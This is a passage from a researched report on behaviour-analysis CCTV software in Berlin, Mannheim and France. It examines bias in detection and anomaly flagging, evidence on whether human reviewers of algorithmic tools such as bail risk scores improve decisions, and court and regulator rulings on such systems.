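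Most of the behaviour software in use relies on smaller, specialised models. It first finds the people in the picture, and the differences by skin tone at this step seem small. *FACET* (2023) tested a standard detector on photographs and counted a person as found if the detector's box overlapped them reasonably well. The detector found 99.0 percent of people with the lightest skin and 98.6 percent of those at level 8 on a ten-level skin tone scale. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a detector did better on darker skin tones by most measures.

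*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors, and all of them missed children significantly more often than adults. On average, miss rates were similar for men and women, and for people with light and dark skin. The detectors were meant for cars, so the rates may differ for a camera on a wall. But if behaviour software has the same weakness, it will miss some attacks on children because it fails to detect the child.

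There is less evidence on pose estimation, the step that produces the stick figure. FHIBE lets developers compare pose estimation errors between groups, but only on still images, which can't show whether the software keeps track of someone who limps or uses a wheelchair.

To test action recognition models, Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026), in *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, generated 8,400 short videos of a computer-animated person performing 20 ordinary actions. They could give the figure any of seven skin tones while keeping its movements, clothes and background the same. A model that relied only on movement would identify the action the same way whatever the skin tone.

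Three models recognised the animations well enough to test, and all three sometimes changed their answers when the figure's skin colour changed. One classified a cartwheel correctly when the figure had light skin, but classified the same movement as capoeira, an Afro-Brazilian martial art, when the figure had dark skin. TC-CLIP, the most accurate model on the animations, changed its answers most often.

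The researchers then checked whether switching between some pairs of skin tones changed the answers more than switching between others. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, almost no pair stood out. This doesn't rule out bias, because a model could make more mistakes about dark-skinned people without any one pair standing out. But the changed answers don't prove bias either, because the researchers didn't test how often a trivial change, such as a different shirt colour, would also change them. The experiment did not vary age, disability or gait, and it used everyday actions such as jogging and drinking.

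Anomaly detection may have the largest gaps in error rates between groups, because it flags whatever is rare. Suppose 10,000 people cross a square, 50 of them in wheelchairs, and an operator sets the threshold to flag the most unusual 1 percent. If the training data included few wheelchairs, the model may flag all 50 wheelchair users and 50 of the other 9,950 people. If nobody in the square is doing anything wrong, the false positive rate is 100 percent for wheelchair users and 0.5 percent for everyone else, although the overall rate is only 1 percent. Researchers can't use UCF-Crime to check for such gaps, because its labels describe events but not the people in them.

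### What a stick figure still reveals

Markus Müller argued for the Mannheim software on the grounds that a stick figure has no skin colour. That is true of the figure, and it removes one direct route to racial bias. Software that classifies only stick figures could not misclassify a movement because of the person's skin colour.

But a network has to draw the figure from the original image. If it misplaces a dark-skinned man's elbow on a badly lit street, the classifier receives the wrong movement and cannot detect the mistake. Loose clothes that hide the knees can cause the same error. The figure also keeps many other traits that could lead to unequal errors. The last column of this table lists plausible mistakes that have not been measured.

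| Characteristic | What remains in the stick figure | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood | Small size and a child's proportions | Rough play looks like a fight |
| Limp or tremor | The unusual movement itself | An anomaly alert |
| Wheelchair use | A seated body that moves without steps | An anomaly alert, or a missed assault |
| Intoxication | Swaying, stumbling and sudden gestures | A stumble into someone looks like a shove |
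| Sleeping rough | A body lying still for hours | An alert for a helpless person |

A developer could reduce some of these errors by training on a wider range of people. Mannheim's staged fights may not provide that range, because the actors are police officers, who are all adults and rarely use wheelchairs.

Stick figures aren't fully anonymous. Schwarzbeck points out that each person moves in a unique way, so a figure could in principle help to identify someone. That would be difficult with a few rough joint positions from a distant camera, and Berlin's law forbids it. Berlin's software also uses the rest of the image, so it may pick up the clothing or skin colour that the figure leaves out.

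The officer who receives an alert can see all of this anyway. At the official presentation of the Kottbusser Tor system in late October, police staged a fight, and according to Baack and Schwarzbeck the officers saw a clear picture of it. An officer's prejudices can therefore affect the response even if the software treats everyone alike.

People lying on the ground are the hardest case. Berlin's software is meant to report them, and Baack and Schwarzbeck write that most people who lie down at Kottbusser Tor are homeless. A drug user who had been homeless for four years told them that whenever someone calls the police, the homeless person ends up treated as the culprit.

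Suppose 100 rough sleepers and 10 other people lie on the ground in the square in a week, and 5 in each group need help. If the software flags all of them, its precision is 5 percent for rough sleepers and 50 percent for the others. It wrongly flags 95 rough sleepers who are only resting, but only 5 of the many thousands of other people who cross the square without needing help. The software has recognised every posture correctly, so the unequal burden comes from treating lying down as a sign of an emergency.

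Telling the software to ignore anyone in a sleeping bag would remove most of these false alerts, but it would also miss the five rough sleepers who needed an ambulance. In a place with many drug users, rough sleepers may be the people the system could help most. The harm from a false alert depends largely on who responds, since a paramedic would disturb a man's sleep but the police might also search him.

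### What the operators have published

Mannheim has not published any error rates, overall or by group. The French operators' main counts sort alerts by type of event, and the evaluation committee commented on homeless people but gave no rate. Berlin's system is still too new to judge.

Measuring false positives by group would take little extra work. Staff already look at each alert, so they could record the apparent age group of the people in it and whether anyone was using a wheelchair or sleeping rough. They could then compare these records with a random sample of passers-by. To reliably tell a false positive rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.2 percent, they would need about 23,500 harmless people in each group. A square with 100,000 visitors a day would have enough men and women within a day. If one visitor in 200 used a wheelchair, reaching 23,500 wheelchair users would take about seven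 weeks, and longer in practice because many of the same people come back every day.

Missed events are harder to count because real assaults are rare. An evaluator could ask people of different ages, builds and abilities to act out the same falls and fights in front of the cameras, and compare how many the software detects for each group. To check for differences by skin tone or clothing, the evaluator would need the original video as well as the stick figures. Deleting the video immediately protects passers-by, but then no one can later check whether the software drew some people's figures wrongly.

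## Does human review correct the software?

Operators of behaviour software answer most criticism of its errors by saying that a person makes the decision. Berlin's law forbids the software from triggering any measure by itself, and the French Comité d'évaluation calls the software it examined an aid to decisions that never replaces people. Human review is a good answer only if reviewers catch most of the software's mistakes without rejecting too many of its correct alerts. The counts that control rooms have published can't show whether reviewers do this, because alerts are mostly counted as right or wrong according to the reviewer's own verdict. Researchers know much more about judges, who have received risk scores for years and can ignore them.

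### What a score could add

Software could, in theory, help judges make much better bail decisions. In a 2018 study, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and three colleagues trained a machine-learning model on past cases and simulated what would have happened if judges had released the defendants it ranked as safest. Crime would have fallen by up to 24.7 percent with the same share of defendants in jail. Alternatively, jailing would have fallen by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime.

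*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, found only one advanced machine-learning tool in real use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Most tools add up points. In a review of six pretrial tools, the AUC ranged from 64 to 73 percent.

Comparisons between an algorithm and a judge face the selective-labels problem: outcomes are known only for the people the judge released. Released defendants with the same age and record aren't necessarily comparable to a man in jail, because the judge may have jailed him for something missing from the records, such as a threat he made in the courtroom.

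Researchers can get round part of the problem because courts often assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court or commit a crime. A strict judge with 100 similar defendants releases 80, and 14 of them miss court or commit a crime. The researchers then have the algorithm pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. If 6 of those 10 were among the 18, the algorithm's 80 releases include 12 failures, two fewer than the strict judge's. The researchers know these outcomes because the lenient judge actually released all 80 people.

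Without random assignment, the result can depend almost entirely on assumptions about the missing outcomes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) assumed first that none of the jailed defendants in one city would have misbehaved, and then that all of them would have. Depending on the assumption, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

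### Kentucky's judges went back to their old ways

From June 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a defendant's risk level, and recommended that they not require bail if the level was low or moderate. According to The Intercept (2020), the law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. In a large Texas county, a similar policy reduced pretrial detention by 8.5 percent, but for no more than two months.

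The judges may have had good reasons, since someone who uses a tool for years and finds it uninformative should stop relying on it. But a court that bought the tool to change decisions would have seen it succeed in the first few months and might not have checked again.

Explicit advice to judges helped cause the early change in Kentucky. Judges could already see the risk levels before June 2011, and Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that they used them in about 80 percent of cases. The main change was the addition of this advice. Albright compared cases just below the "high risk" cut-off, which received the lenient recommendation, with cases just above it, which did not. After allowing for judges who had previously ignored the risk levels, Albright found that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in these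 borderline cases.

A second check supports the same conclusion. Some defendants faced only minor charges and had no risk factors, so a low score gave the judge no new information. Lenient decisions for them still rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright suggests that judges were more lenient because whoever designed the recommendation would share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. The data are consistent with this explanation but can't show what judges were thinking.

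In Kentucky, the recommendations gave judges cover to release defendants. In a control room, such cover would probably favour sending a patrol, because an officer who dismisses an alert minutes before a stabbing leaves a record of the mistake, while one who sends a patrol to two friends hugging only wastes some time. If Albright is right, software that displays "send a patrol" will get more patrols sent than software that displays the same scene without advice, even though the officer has learned nothing more about the scene.

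### Most judges' overrides made things worse

Angelova and colleagues studied what happens when judges disagree with an algorithmic tool, which a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States used from 2016 to early 2020. Judges received a written report with two scores from 1 to 6, a recommendation to release or detain, and details that the algorithm didn't use, such as where the defendant lived. They generally decided from this report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

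The judges overrode the tool's recommendation in 18 percent of cases. They detained about 12 percent of the defendants the tool would have released, and released more than half of those it would have detained. To avoid penalising judges for leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. The comparison therefore measured only how well judges chose whom to release.

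By this measure, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. On average, the choices of those who did worse raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of all the judges would have done better by picking their overrides at random.

The better judges had similar politics, demographics and years of experience to the others, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events, becoming more likely to detain low-risk defendants after someone in another case had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

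This suggests that human reviewers can improve on software if they have relevant information that it lacks and can ignore what is irrelevant. An officer who has worked at Kottbusser Tor for years may recognise the man on the mattress and know that he is all right. The same officer may see a threat in every group of young men in the week after a stabbing. Berlin's reviewers are police officers, and the police in Crundall and Eyre-Jackson's experiment were more inclined than the public to predict a crime, whether or not one followed. The finding about judges' earlier careers comes from a single city, so it is only a hint that police experience could make this kind of review worse.

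Radiologists may be a closer parallel than judges, because they check a machine's reading of an image. Angelova and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and others in which algorithmic predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless they also had contextual information. A 2021 review covered 53 articles that compared people, algorithms, and people with algorithms on the same task, and people with algorithms did best in only 16.

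### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the most direct test of whether a score improves a judge's decisions. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers randomly chose half of all first hearings after an arrest. In that half, the court commissioner, who acts as the judge, received the results of the Public Safety Assessment. In the other half, the commissioner decided without them. The assessment uses nine factors to estimate a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a crime and committing a violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation either to release the defendant on a signature or to require cash bail.

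The latest analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), uses interim data on 1,891 cases, about 40 percent of the trial. The percentages below come from the counts in the paper's 2024 preprint.

| | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
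| Cash bail when the tool recommended release | 15% | 11% |
| Decisions that differed from the tool's | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Seeing the tool's recommendation made the commissioner agree with it slightly more often, and changed who had to pay bail more than how many people had to pay it. The rate of wrong decisions, meaning bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble or release for someone who would not, was about the same with and without the tool. The commissioner's extra agreement with the tool must therefore have introduced about as many errors as it removed.

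The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), covers the whole trial and reaches the same conclusion. Some decisions changed considerably when the commissioner saw the score. Of the defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45 percent were released on a signature when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58 percent when the commissioner did not. Yet among all defendants, 28 percent of those whose scores were shown and 27 percent of those whose scores were not were accused of a new crime before their case ended, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

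Danser and colleagues offer two likely reasons. First, the scores did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County, so following them more closely could not help much. Second, bail seemed to make little difference to how defendants behaved. The researchers estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature but not if they had to pay bail. The second reason applies to cameras too. A control room could review every alert correctly and still not prevent a fight if patrols arrive after it is over.

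Removing the commissioner would not have helped. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that the tool deciding alone would have been harsher and imposed more unnecessary bail, especially on non-white defendants. They found the same for Llama 3, an open language model from 2024 that is now far behind the best. Whether the commissioner or the tool is better depends partly on how bad an unnecessary bail order is compared with a wrong release. For violent crime, the commissioner did better even when an unnecessary order counted as only about a third as bad as a wrong release. The tool was not clearly better at any weighting they tried.

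This seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues, who found that the algorithm beat nearly all the judges, but much of the difference may come from the tests. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranked people. The Dane County researchers tested the actual recommendations, which also depended on the threshold the county had chosen. A tool that ranks people well but uses a strict threshold would pass the first test and fail the second. Camera software can also rank people well but use a badly chosen threshold. The operator's main contribution is then to compensate for that threshold, which a technician could change.

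Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the literature as a whole that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also find little evidence on when overriding a tool helps.

### When people overrule the tool for some and not for others

Even a tool that treats groups alike can lead to unequal decisions if judges follow it selectively. Albright examined this in a 2019 paper on Kentucky. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports that judges were more likely to ignore the advice to release a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was Black, although the article credits Albright's study to Stevenson. Judges seemed to read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black ones.

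A gap like this could arise without any judge treating two similar people differently, if judges in counties with many Black defendants ignored the tool more often for everyone. The defendants would be worse off either way, but the remedies differ. Shang (2025), in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*, reported that the Data Collaborative for Justice had found that New York City judges departed from assessment recommendations, and did so inconsistently across races.

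An auditor who tests only the software would miss all of this. In a control room, the auditor would also have to compare what officers did after similar alerts about different people.

### What a control room can check

Critics of camera systems mostly worry about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Schwarzbeck expects it to make Berlin's officers more likely to send a patrol than to dismiss an alert. That is possible, but the judges in these studies often ignored their tools, and the officers in Cannes dismissed thousands of alarms without sending anyone. Reviewers will probably learn to dismiss alerts if all the ones they see are false, and are more likely to accept them without checking if they see only a few a day and most are correct.

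The Alexanderplatz example shows how much the reviewer matters. The software there sent 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones a day. The table adds four operators and their habits, all invented.

| Operator | Correct alerts acted on | False alerts acted on | Share of responses that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| Ignores most alerts | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| Defers to the software | 89 | 500 | 15% |
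| Careful overall, but uneven | 86 | 50 | 63% |

Review can correct a great deal, since the software alone is right 8 percent of the time and the careful operator raises that to 63 percent. The operator who ignores most alerts scores even higher on this measure but misses half of the incidents that the software found. A police force that published only the share of justified responses would reward that operator.

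The uneven operator has the same totals as the careful one, so the table would not show if this operator treated one group more harshly than another. Suppose half the false alerts concern teenagers and half concern adults, and the uneven operator acts on 8 percent of the false alerts about teenagers and 2 percent of those about adults. Officers then stop about 40 innocent teenagers and 10 innocent adults a day.

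The operators can catch the 10 incidents for which the software sent no alert only if they happen to be watching the right screen.

Reviewers have limited time to check each alert. Those 1,089 alerts would arrive every 79 seconds on average. If each took 30 seconds to check, the work would keep one person busy for about nine hours a day, which several officers could manage in shifts. At Cannes, where an alert came every half-minute, checks of that length would have taken up all of one person's time.

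The problem is much larger on national networks. The Comité d'évaluation notes that the railway operator SNCF has about 70,000 cameras, 50,000 of them on trains, and only a few dozen video operators. SNCF connected only a small part of this network to the trial software. Suppose it connected all of it and had 12 operators on duty at any time. If each camera sent one false alert a month, each operator would receive one about every seven minutes. If each camera sent one a day, each operator would receive one about every 15 seconds. A shopkeeper might think one false alert a day from a camera is quite good, but a railway would need many times the staff to review alerts at that rate.

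The French software did not show why it had raised an alert, which the committee lists among the features that affected its performance. Operators had to work out for themselves whether it had reacted to a suitcase, a person on the tracks or a reflection. This takes a second when the picture shows one person on an empty track, but with 200 people in view it could take longer than the operator has, and the operator may dismiss a correct alert after failing to find the cause.

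But hiding the reason for an alert would make the operator judge the picture independently, which is the point of a second opinion. An operator who sees a red box labelled "weapon" expects a weapon, and may well mistake a dark phone inside the box for a gun. A reasonable compromise would be to mark the place in the picture but hide the label until the operator has entered a verdict. That would add a second or two per alert, and a control room could test whether it reduces errors.

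Supervisors could also test the reviewers by mixing recorded clips with known answers into the live alerts. The clips could show the same shove between people of different ages or in different clothes. If a reviewer accepted a clip of two friends hugging as an assault, or dismissed a clip of a real attack, the supervisor would know within the hour, without waiting for a real crime. The system would have to intercept any order to send a patrol in response to a test clip.

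### A snack bag in Baltimore County

Police can still respond to a false alert after reviewers have correctly cancelled it. In October 2025, gun-detection software at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's snack bag as a gun. Security staff looked at the image, saw that there was no gun and cancelled the alert. But the principal missed the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for more police. Officers arrived and handcuffed the student at gunpoint.

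The software in this case detected objects and did not forecast behaviour. The reviewers only had to decide whether an object in a picture was a gun, and they decided correctly. The failure came afterwards, because the correction didn't reach everyone who had received the alert. A school could prevent this by holding each alert until a reviewer confirms it, though this would delay the response if the gun is real. Alternatively, it could send alerts immediately and make sure that any cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert, including officers already on their way.

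The officers in Baltimore County could search the student, find the snack bag and see what had gone wrong. But finding nothing on someone flagged for loitering would not show that the software was wrong, so an officer who had trusted the alert would have little reason to stop.

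## What have courts and regulators decided?

An officer who stops someone because of an alert needs legal grounds for the stop, and courts have said little about whether an alert can provide them. The decisions closest to behaviour software come from France. They mostly concern whether any law permits software to analyse camera images, and say very little about whether the software works. Other rulings concern risk scores, police databases or facial recognition. They bind a camera operator only where the same general law applies, and otherwise suggest how a court might reason.

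### Secret formulas

In 2013, prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. When sentencing him to six years in prison, the judge mentioned that COMPAS had rated him a high risk. The developer kept the formula secret, so Loomis could not see how it weighed the facts about him. He argued that this denied him due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure.

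In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence because he could check the answers and records that went into his risk score, and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But the court said that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also ordered that reports containing the scores carry warnings, including that the formula is secret and that the scores describe groups rather than individuals. It is hard to tell whether judges obey the first rule, because they can't forget a score they have read.

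The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts and concerns sentencing. By analogy, a man prosecuted after a camera alert would be better off than Loomis if the software had flagged a punch, because the court could watch the video. He would be no better off if it had flagged him for loitering.

### Liability for a wrong score

New Jersey released Jules Black in April 2017, a day after police arrested him on a gun charge. The court had used the Public Safety Assessment, the tool that researchers later tested in Dane County. Prosecutors said Black killed Christian Rodgers within days of his release. Rodgers's mother sued the foundation behind the tool under the state's product liability law.

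In Rodgers v. Christie (2020), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected the claim because the tool was not a product. The foundation did not distribute it commercially, and it consisted of information and recommendations rather than anything physical. Someone injured in an attack that a camera missed could sue a company that sells its software commercially, but a court might still reject the claim because the software provides only information and recommendations. The Third Circuit was interpreting one state's statute, and it did not make the decision a precedent.

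### Police action on a forecast

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept a list of people it thought likely to commit crimes and sent deputies to their homes. In FOX 13 News' *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*, resident Robert Jones said that deputies visited him hundreds of times between May 2015 and May 2016. They arrested his son, a minor, 16 times. They arrested Jones six times, including once over long grass and once over the numbers on his rented house. Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit* (2024) reports that body camera footage backed up claims that deputies used such minor violations to retaliate against people on the list. The office had earlier defended the programme, saying it connected past offenders with help and had reduced crime.

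Jones and other residents sued, and a federal judge refused to dismiss the case in August 2021, according to the Institute for Justice's *Pasco Families Win Round One in Lawsuit Challenging Predictive Policing Program* (2021). The sheriff settled just before trial in December 2024. Reason reports that the office acknowledged exceeding the implied permission that lets an officer, like any visitor, walk up to a front door and knock, and interfering with the residents' rights under the First, Fourth and Fourteenth Amendments. Wilson (2024), writing for the residents' law firm in *Case Closed*, adds that the sheriff pledged never to resume the programme. The settlement was $105,000, according to 101.5 The Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff’s Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*.

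Because the case never reached trial, no court decided whether police may keep such a list. The admission concerns what deputies did at people's doors, and it would have been just as damaging if the list had been accurate. A camera system would raise the same issue if it recognised people from one visit to the next and officers kept returning to those it flagged.

United States v. Curry (2020) is better known for what its judges wrote about predictive policing than for its ruling. In 2017, police in Richmond, Virginia, heard gunshots near a housing estate and within a minute came across several men walking away. The officers told the men to lift their shirts to show they had no guns. Billy Curry did not fully comply, and after a struggle officers found a revolver. The full US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit held that the stop was unlawful because the officers had no reason to suspect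 Curry in particular, and the emergency did not excuse that.

Judge Wilkinson, dissenting, warned that the decision would badly damage predictive policing, and argued that people in violent neighbourhoods deserve the protection it offers. Chief Judge Gregory replied that those residents should not have to give up their rights to get it. Judge Thacker wrote that an algorithm is only as good as its data. None of these remarks is binding, because no forecasting software had prompted the stop. The ruling matters more for cameras in the five states the court covers. It found that gunshots officers heard themselves did not justify stopping whoever was nearby, so an alert that violence may be about to start somewhere on a square is unlikely to justify such stops either.

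### How far the state may analyse people's data

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine records on work, benefits, taxes and other matters and flag people who might be committing fraud. It aimed the system at poorer neighbourhoods and refused to disclose the risk model. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague found that the legislation behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but objected that it could not verify how SyRI worked and that the state did not automatically tell people it had flagged them. Secrecy therefore helped to bring down the whole scheme, whereas the Wisconsin court had responded to a secret formula by requiring warnings.

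Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set out a more general test in February 2023. Police in Hesse were using Palantir software to search and link their databases under a state law, and Hamburg had passed a similar law. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September to rewrite its own. It held that analysing data can intrude on people's rights again after it has been collected, because the analysis can reveal things that no single record shows. The intrusion grows with the amount and variety of data and the complexity of the method, and self-learning software makes it more serious. Police may use the most intrusive analysis only when there are concrete signs of danger to something especially important, such as a person's life.

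In June 2022, the EU Court of Justice ruled in Case C-817/19 on an EU directive that requires member states to compare airline passenger records with police databases and with criteria set in advance. The court upheld the directive but ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention. It also required staff to check every match individually. In 2018 and 2019, staff had rejected the matches for at least five in six of the people the automated comparison flagged.

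The French camera software did not learn while in use, so it would avoid the clearest part of that prohibition. But the court was also concerned that people could not effectively challenge a match if nobody could explain why the program had produced it. A neural network is just as hard to explain after its developers freeze it, so it is unclear how much freezing would help.

These three rulings deal with files about identified people, while a camera may analyse a passer-by for a second and keep nothing. That makes the intrusion smaller but probably doesn't remove it. Germany's Constitutional Court held in 2018 that automatically scanning a number plate interferes with the driver's rights, even if there is no match and the police delete the data at once. A court could easily apply the same reasoning to a camera that analyses a passer-by as a stick figure.

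### The duty to look for errors

R (Bridges) v South Wales Police (2020) concerned facial recognition, but much of the ruling applies to any software that British police use on the public. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had been near police facial recognition cameras in Cardiff once while shopping and once at a protest. The Court of Appeal found that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras.

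The court also found that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups. The court did not find that the software was biased, but the force had never tried to find out whether it made more mistakes about women or ethnic minorities. For commercial reasons, the manufacturer would not reveal its training data, but the court said this did not relieve the police of their duty. It also said that having an officer check each match was not enough, because officers make mistakes too.

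The equality duty applies to everything a police force does, so a force in England or Wales that bought behaviour software would also have to check it for bias. The point about discretion applies only by analogy. A force that let each operator type in a description of suspicious behaviour would give individual officers at least as much discretion as South Wales Police did.

London's Metropolitan Police kept a Gangs Matrix that scored people for their risk of gang violence. In November 2018, the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, found that the Matrix did not clearly distinguish victims from offenders, that some boroughs kept informal lists of people who had been removed from it, and that police shared its contents too widely. The regulator ordered the police to fix these failings, and the force abandoned the Matrix in 2024. The same data protection rules would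 apply to any list that a force built from camera alerts.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used consumer protection law against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that staff followed, searched or publicly accused customers after false matches, and that false matches were more common in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas. It also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy or tracked its false matches. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, in a settlement announced in December 2023.

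The settlement binds only Rite Aid, but the FTC argued that failing to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm is itself an unfair practice. It could make the same argument about a shop that never counted how often its theft alerts were wrong.

### Cameras in French streets

France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld the law behind the Olympic trial in May 2023. *Proposition de loi visant à améliorer la protection des commerçants* (Midy, 2026) lists the safeguards the court relied on. The law allowed the software only at events with a particular risk of serious harm, and risks to property did not count. Each authorisation lasted at most a month, and the software could report only events listed in advance. The law also excluded biometric data, required that the public be informed and kept people in control of the software.

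Some of these safeguards were weak in practice. La Quadrature du Net's *Plainte contre un traitement de vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (2024), a complaint by a French digital rights group, concerns the Paris police's use of the software at eleven Olympic sites. The police prefect signed the authorisation on 25 July 2024, for use from the next day, but published it only on the evening of 30 July. For four days, people could not read the decision or ask a court to suspend it. The group asked the CNIL, the French data protection authority, to investigate and penalise the police.

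Many towns had no such law to rely on. The CNIL's *Tables Informatique & Libertés* (2025) summarises a July 2024 formal notice to a municipality whose software alerted police to vehicles driving the wrong way and to gatherings of more than a set number of people. The CNIL held that police may not use such cameras in public places without a specific law, because continuous analysis of people's features or behaviour could affect basic freedoms. Midy reports that the CNIL ordered six municipalities to stop similar uses.

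A court reached a similar result in Moirans, a small town near Grenoble. A resident asked to see documents about the town's cameras and discovered that the town was using Briefcam, a program that searches recorded footage. Users could filter people by sex, height, clothing or how they moved around, and follow someone from one camera to another. The town argued that it had not activated facial recognition or the module that sends alerts.

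The Tribunal administratif de Grenoble, in *M. B... et Association La Quadrature du Net* (2025), found that this made no difference, because the footage showed identifiable people. Systematic automated analysis needs special safeguards, and the town had not set any or defined a purpose. The court found a breach of Article 8 and of data protection law. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Justice finally finds Briefcam unlawful*, the court ordered the town to stop using the software immediately. It did not rule on the claimants' other arguments, including that the town needed a specific law.

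The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, settled that point for live analysis a year later in *Municipality of Nice* (2026). Nice wanted to use software to detect cars parked illegally outside schools and alert the municipal police. French law allows cameras on public roads for purposes such as preventing assaults and detecting traffic offences, but does not mention algorithms. The court held that this omission did not permit systematic, automated analysis of the images. It added that the result would be the same even if the software did not count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

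The Nice system flagged cars, but the reasoning covers all systematic analysis of public CCTV, so behaviour software in French streets would also need a law to authorise it. The ruling does not settle whether such analysis would be proportionate if parliament allowed it. A new law would have to satisfy the Conseil constitutionnel, which has so far approved only a short trial with a fixed list of events, none of which required the software to judge what someone was about to do.

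A case about Marseille was more closely related to software that analyses behaviour. La Quadrature du Net (2023) quotes a description of the city's plan to spot abandoned objects, recognise brawls automatically and follow the course of demonstrations. The group and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, sued in January 2020. A judge refused to suspend the project that March, and more than three years later the group was still arguing the case on appeal. Even a successful challenge can therefore be decided long after a system has started operating.

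### The dispute over shop cameras

Veesion, which sells the shoplifting software, disagrees with the CNIL about whether shops also need a specific law. The dispute is about the right to object, which in some circumstances lets people refuse to have their data processed. The CNIL argues that software meant to catch thieves can't work if anyone may opt out. A law would therefore have to remove that right, and no such law exists.

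Veesion's *Response to Public consultation n°10/2024* (2024) replies that EU data protection law lets a company process data without a special law if it has a legitimate interest, such as preventing theft. It also argues that thieves are unlikely to draw attention to themselves by objecting, and that software that analyses only gestures is less intrusive than a guard who may judge people by their looks.

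Veesion doesn't explain how a shop would let customers opt out, though it may be right about thieves. The software would have to recognise customers who had objected in order to ignore them, which is difficult if it isn't allowed to identify anyone. Even Midy, who wants to legalise the software, told the Assemblée nationale's law committee that a right to object would be impractical, and proposed that shops put up notices instead.

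In June 2024, the judge for urgent applications at the Conseil d'État refused Veesion's request for relief against the CNIL's position. Such orders are provisional and do not settle who is right. The Nice ruling has since weakened Veesion's case. Midy notes that the article of law interpreted in that ruling also covers cameras in shops, so a court would probably treat the fact that it does not mention algorithms in the same way. But the ruling concerned a public authority filming public roads, and Veesion could still argue that private shops are different.

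Euronews (2026) reports that the CNIL considers commercial use of the software prohibited without a specific law, yet Midy estimates that 2,000 to 3,000 French shops use such technology. The bill he supports would go further than the Olympic law because its purpose is to protect property. The Conseil constitutionnel approved the Olympic trial partly because it excluded that purpose.

### Berlin's law before the courts

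Unlike the French towns, Berlin has a law that allows behaviour analysis. Its parliament passed the amendment in December 2025, according to the Weizenbaum-Institut's *Stellungnahme zur Novellierung des Allgemeinen Sicherheits- und Ordnungsgesetzes Berlin (ASOG Bln)*. The Greens and the Left have challenged the police law in court. No ruling appears to be public, and the cameras are running.

Critics outside the case have raised objections that are likely to come up in it. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights organisation, argued that the draft did not meet the Constitutional Court's requirements for serious intrusions and placed everyone at a supposed crime hotspot under general suspicion. Verfassungsblog's *Try harder hilft selten* (2026) objects that the rules are vague and that there is no evidence the measure works.

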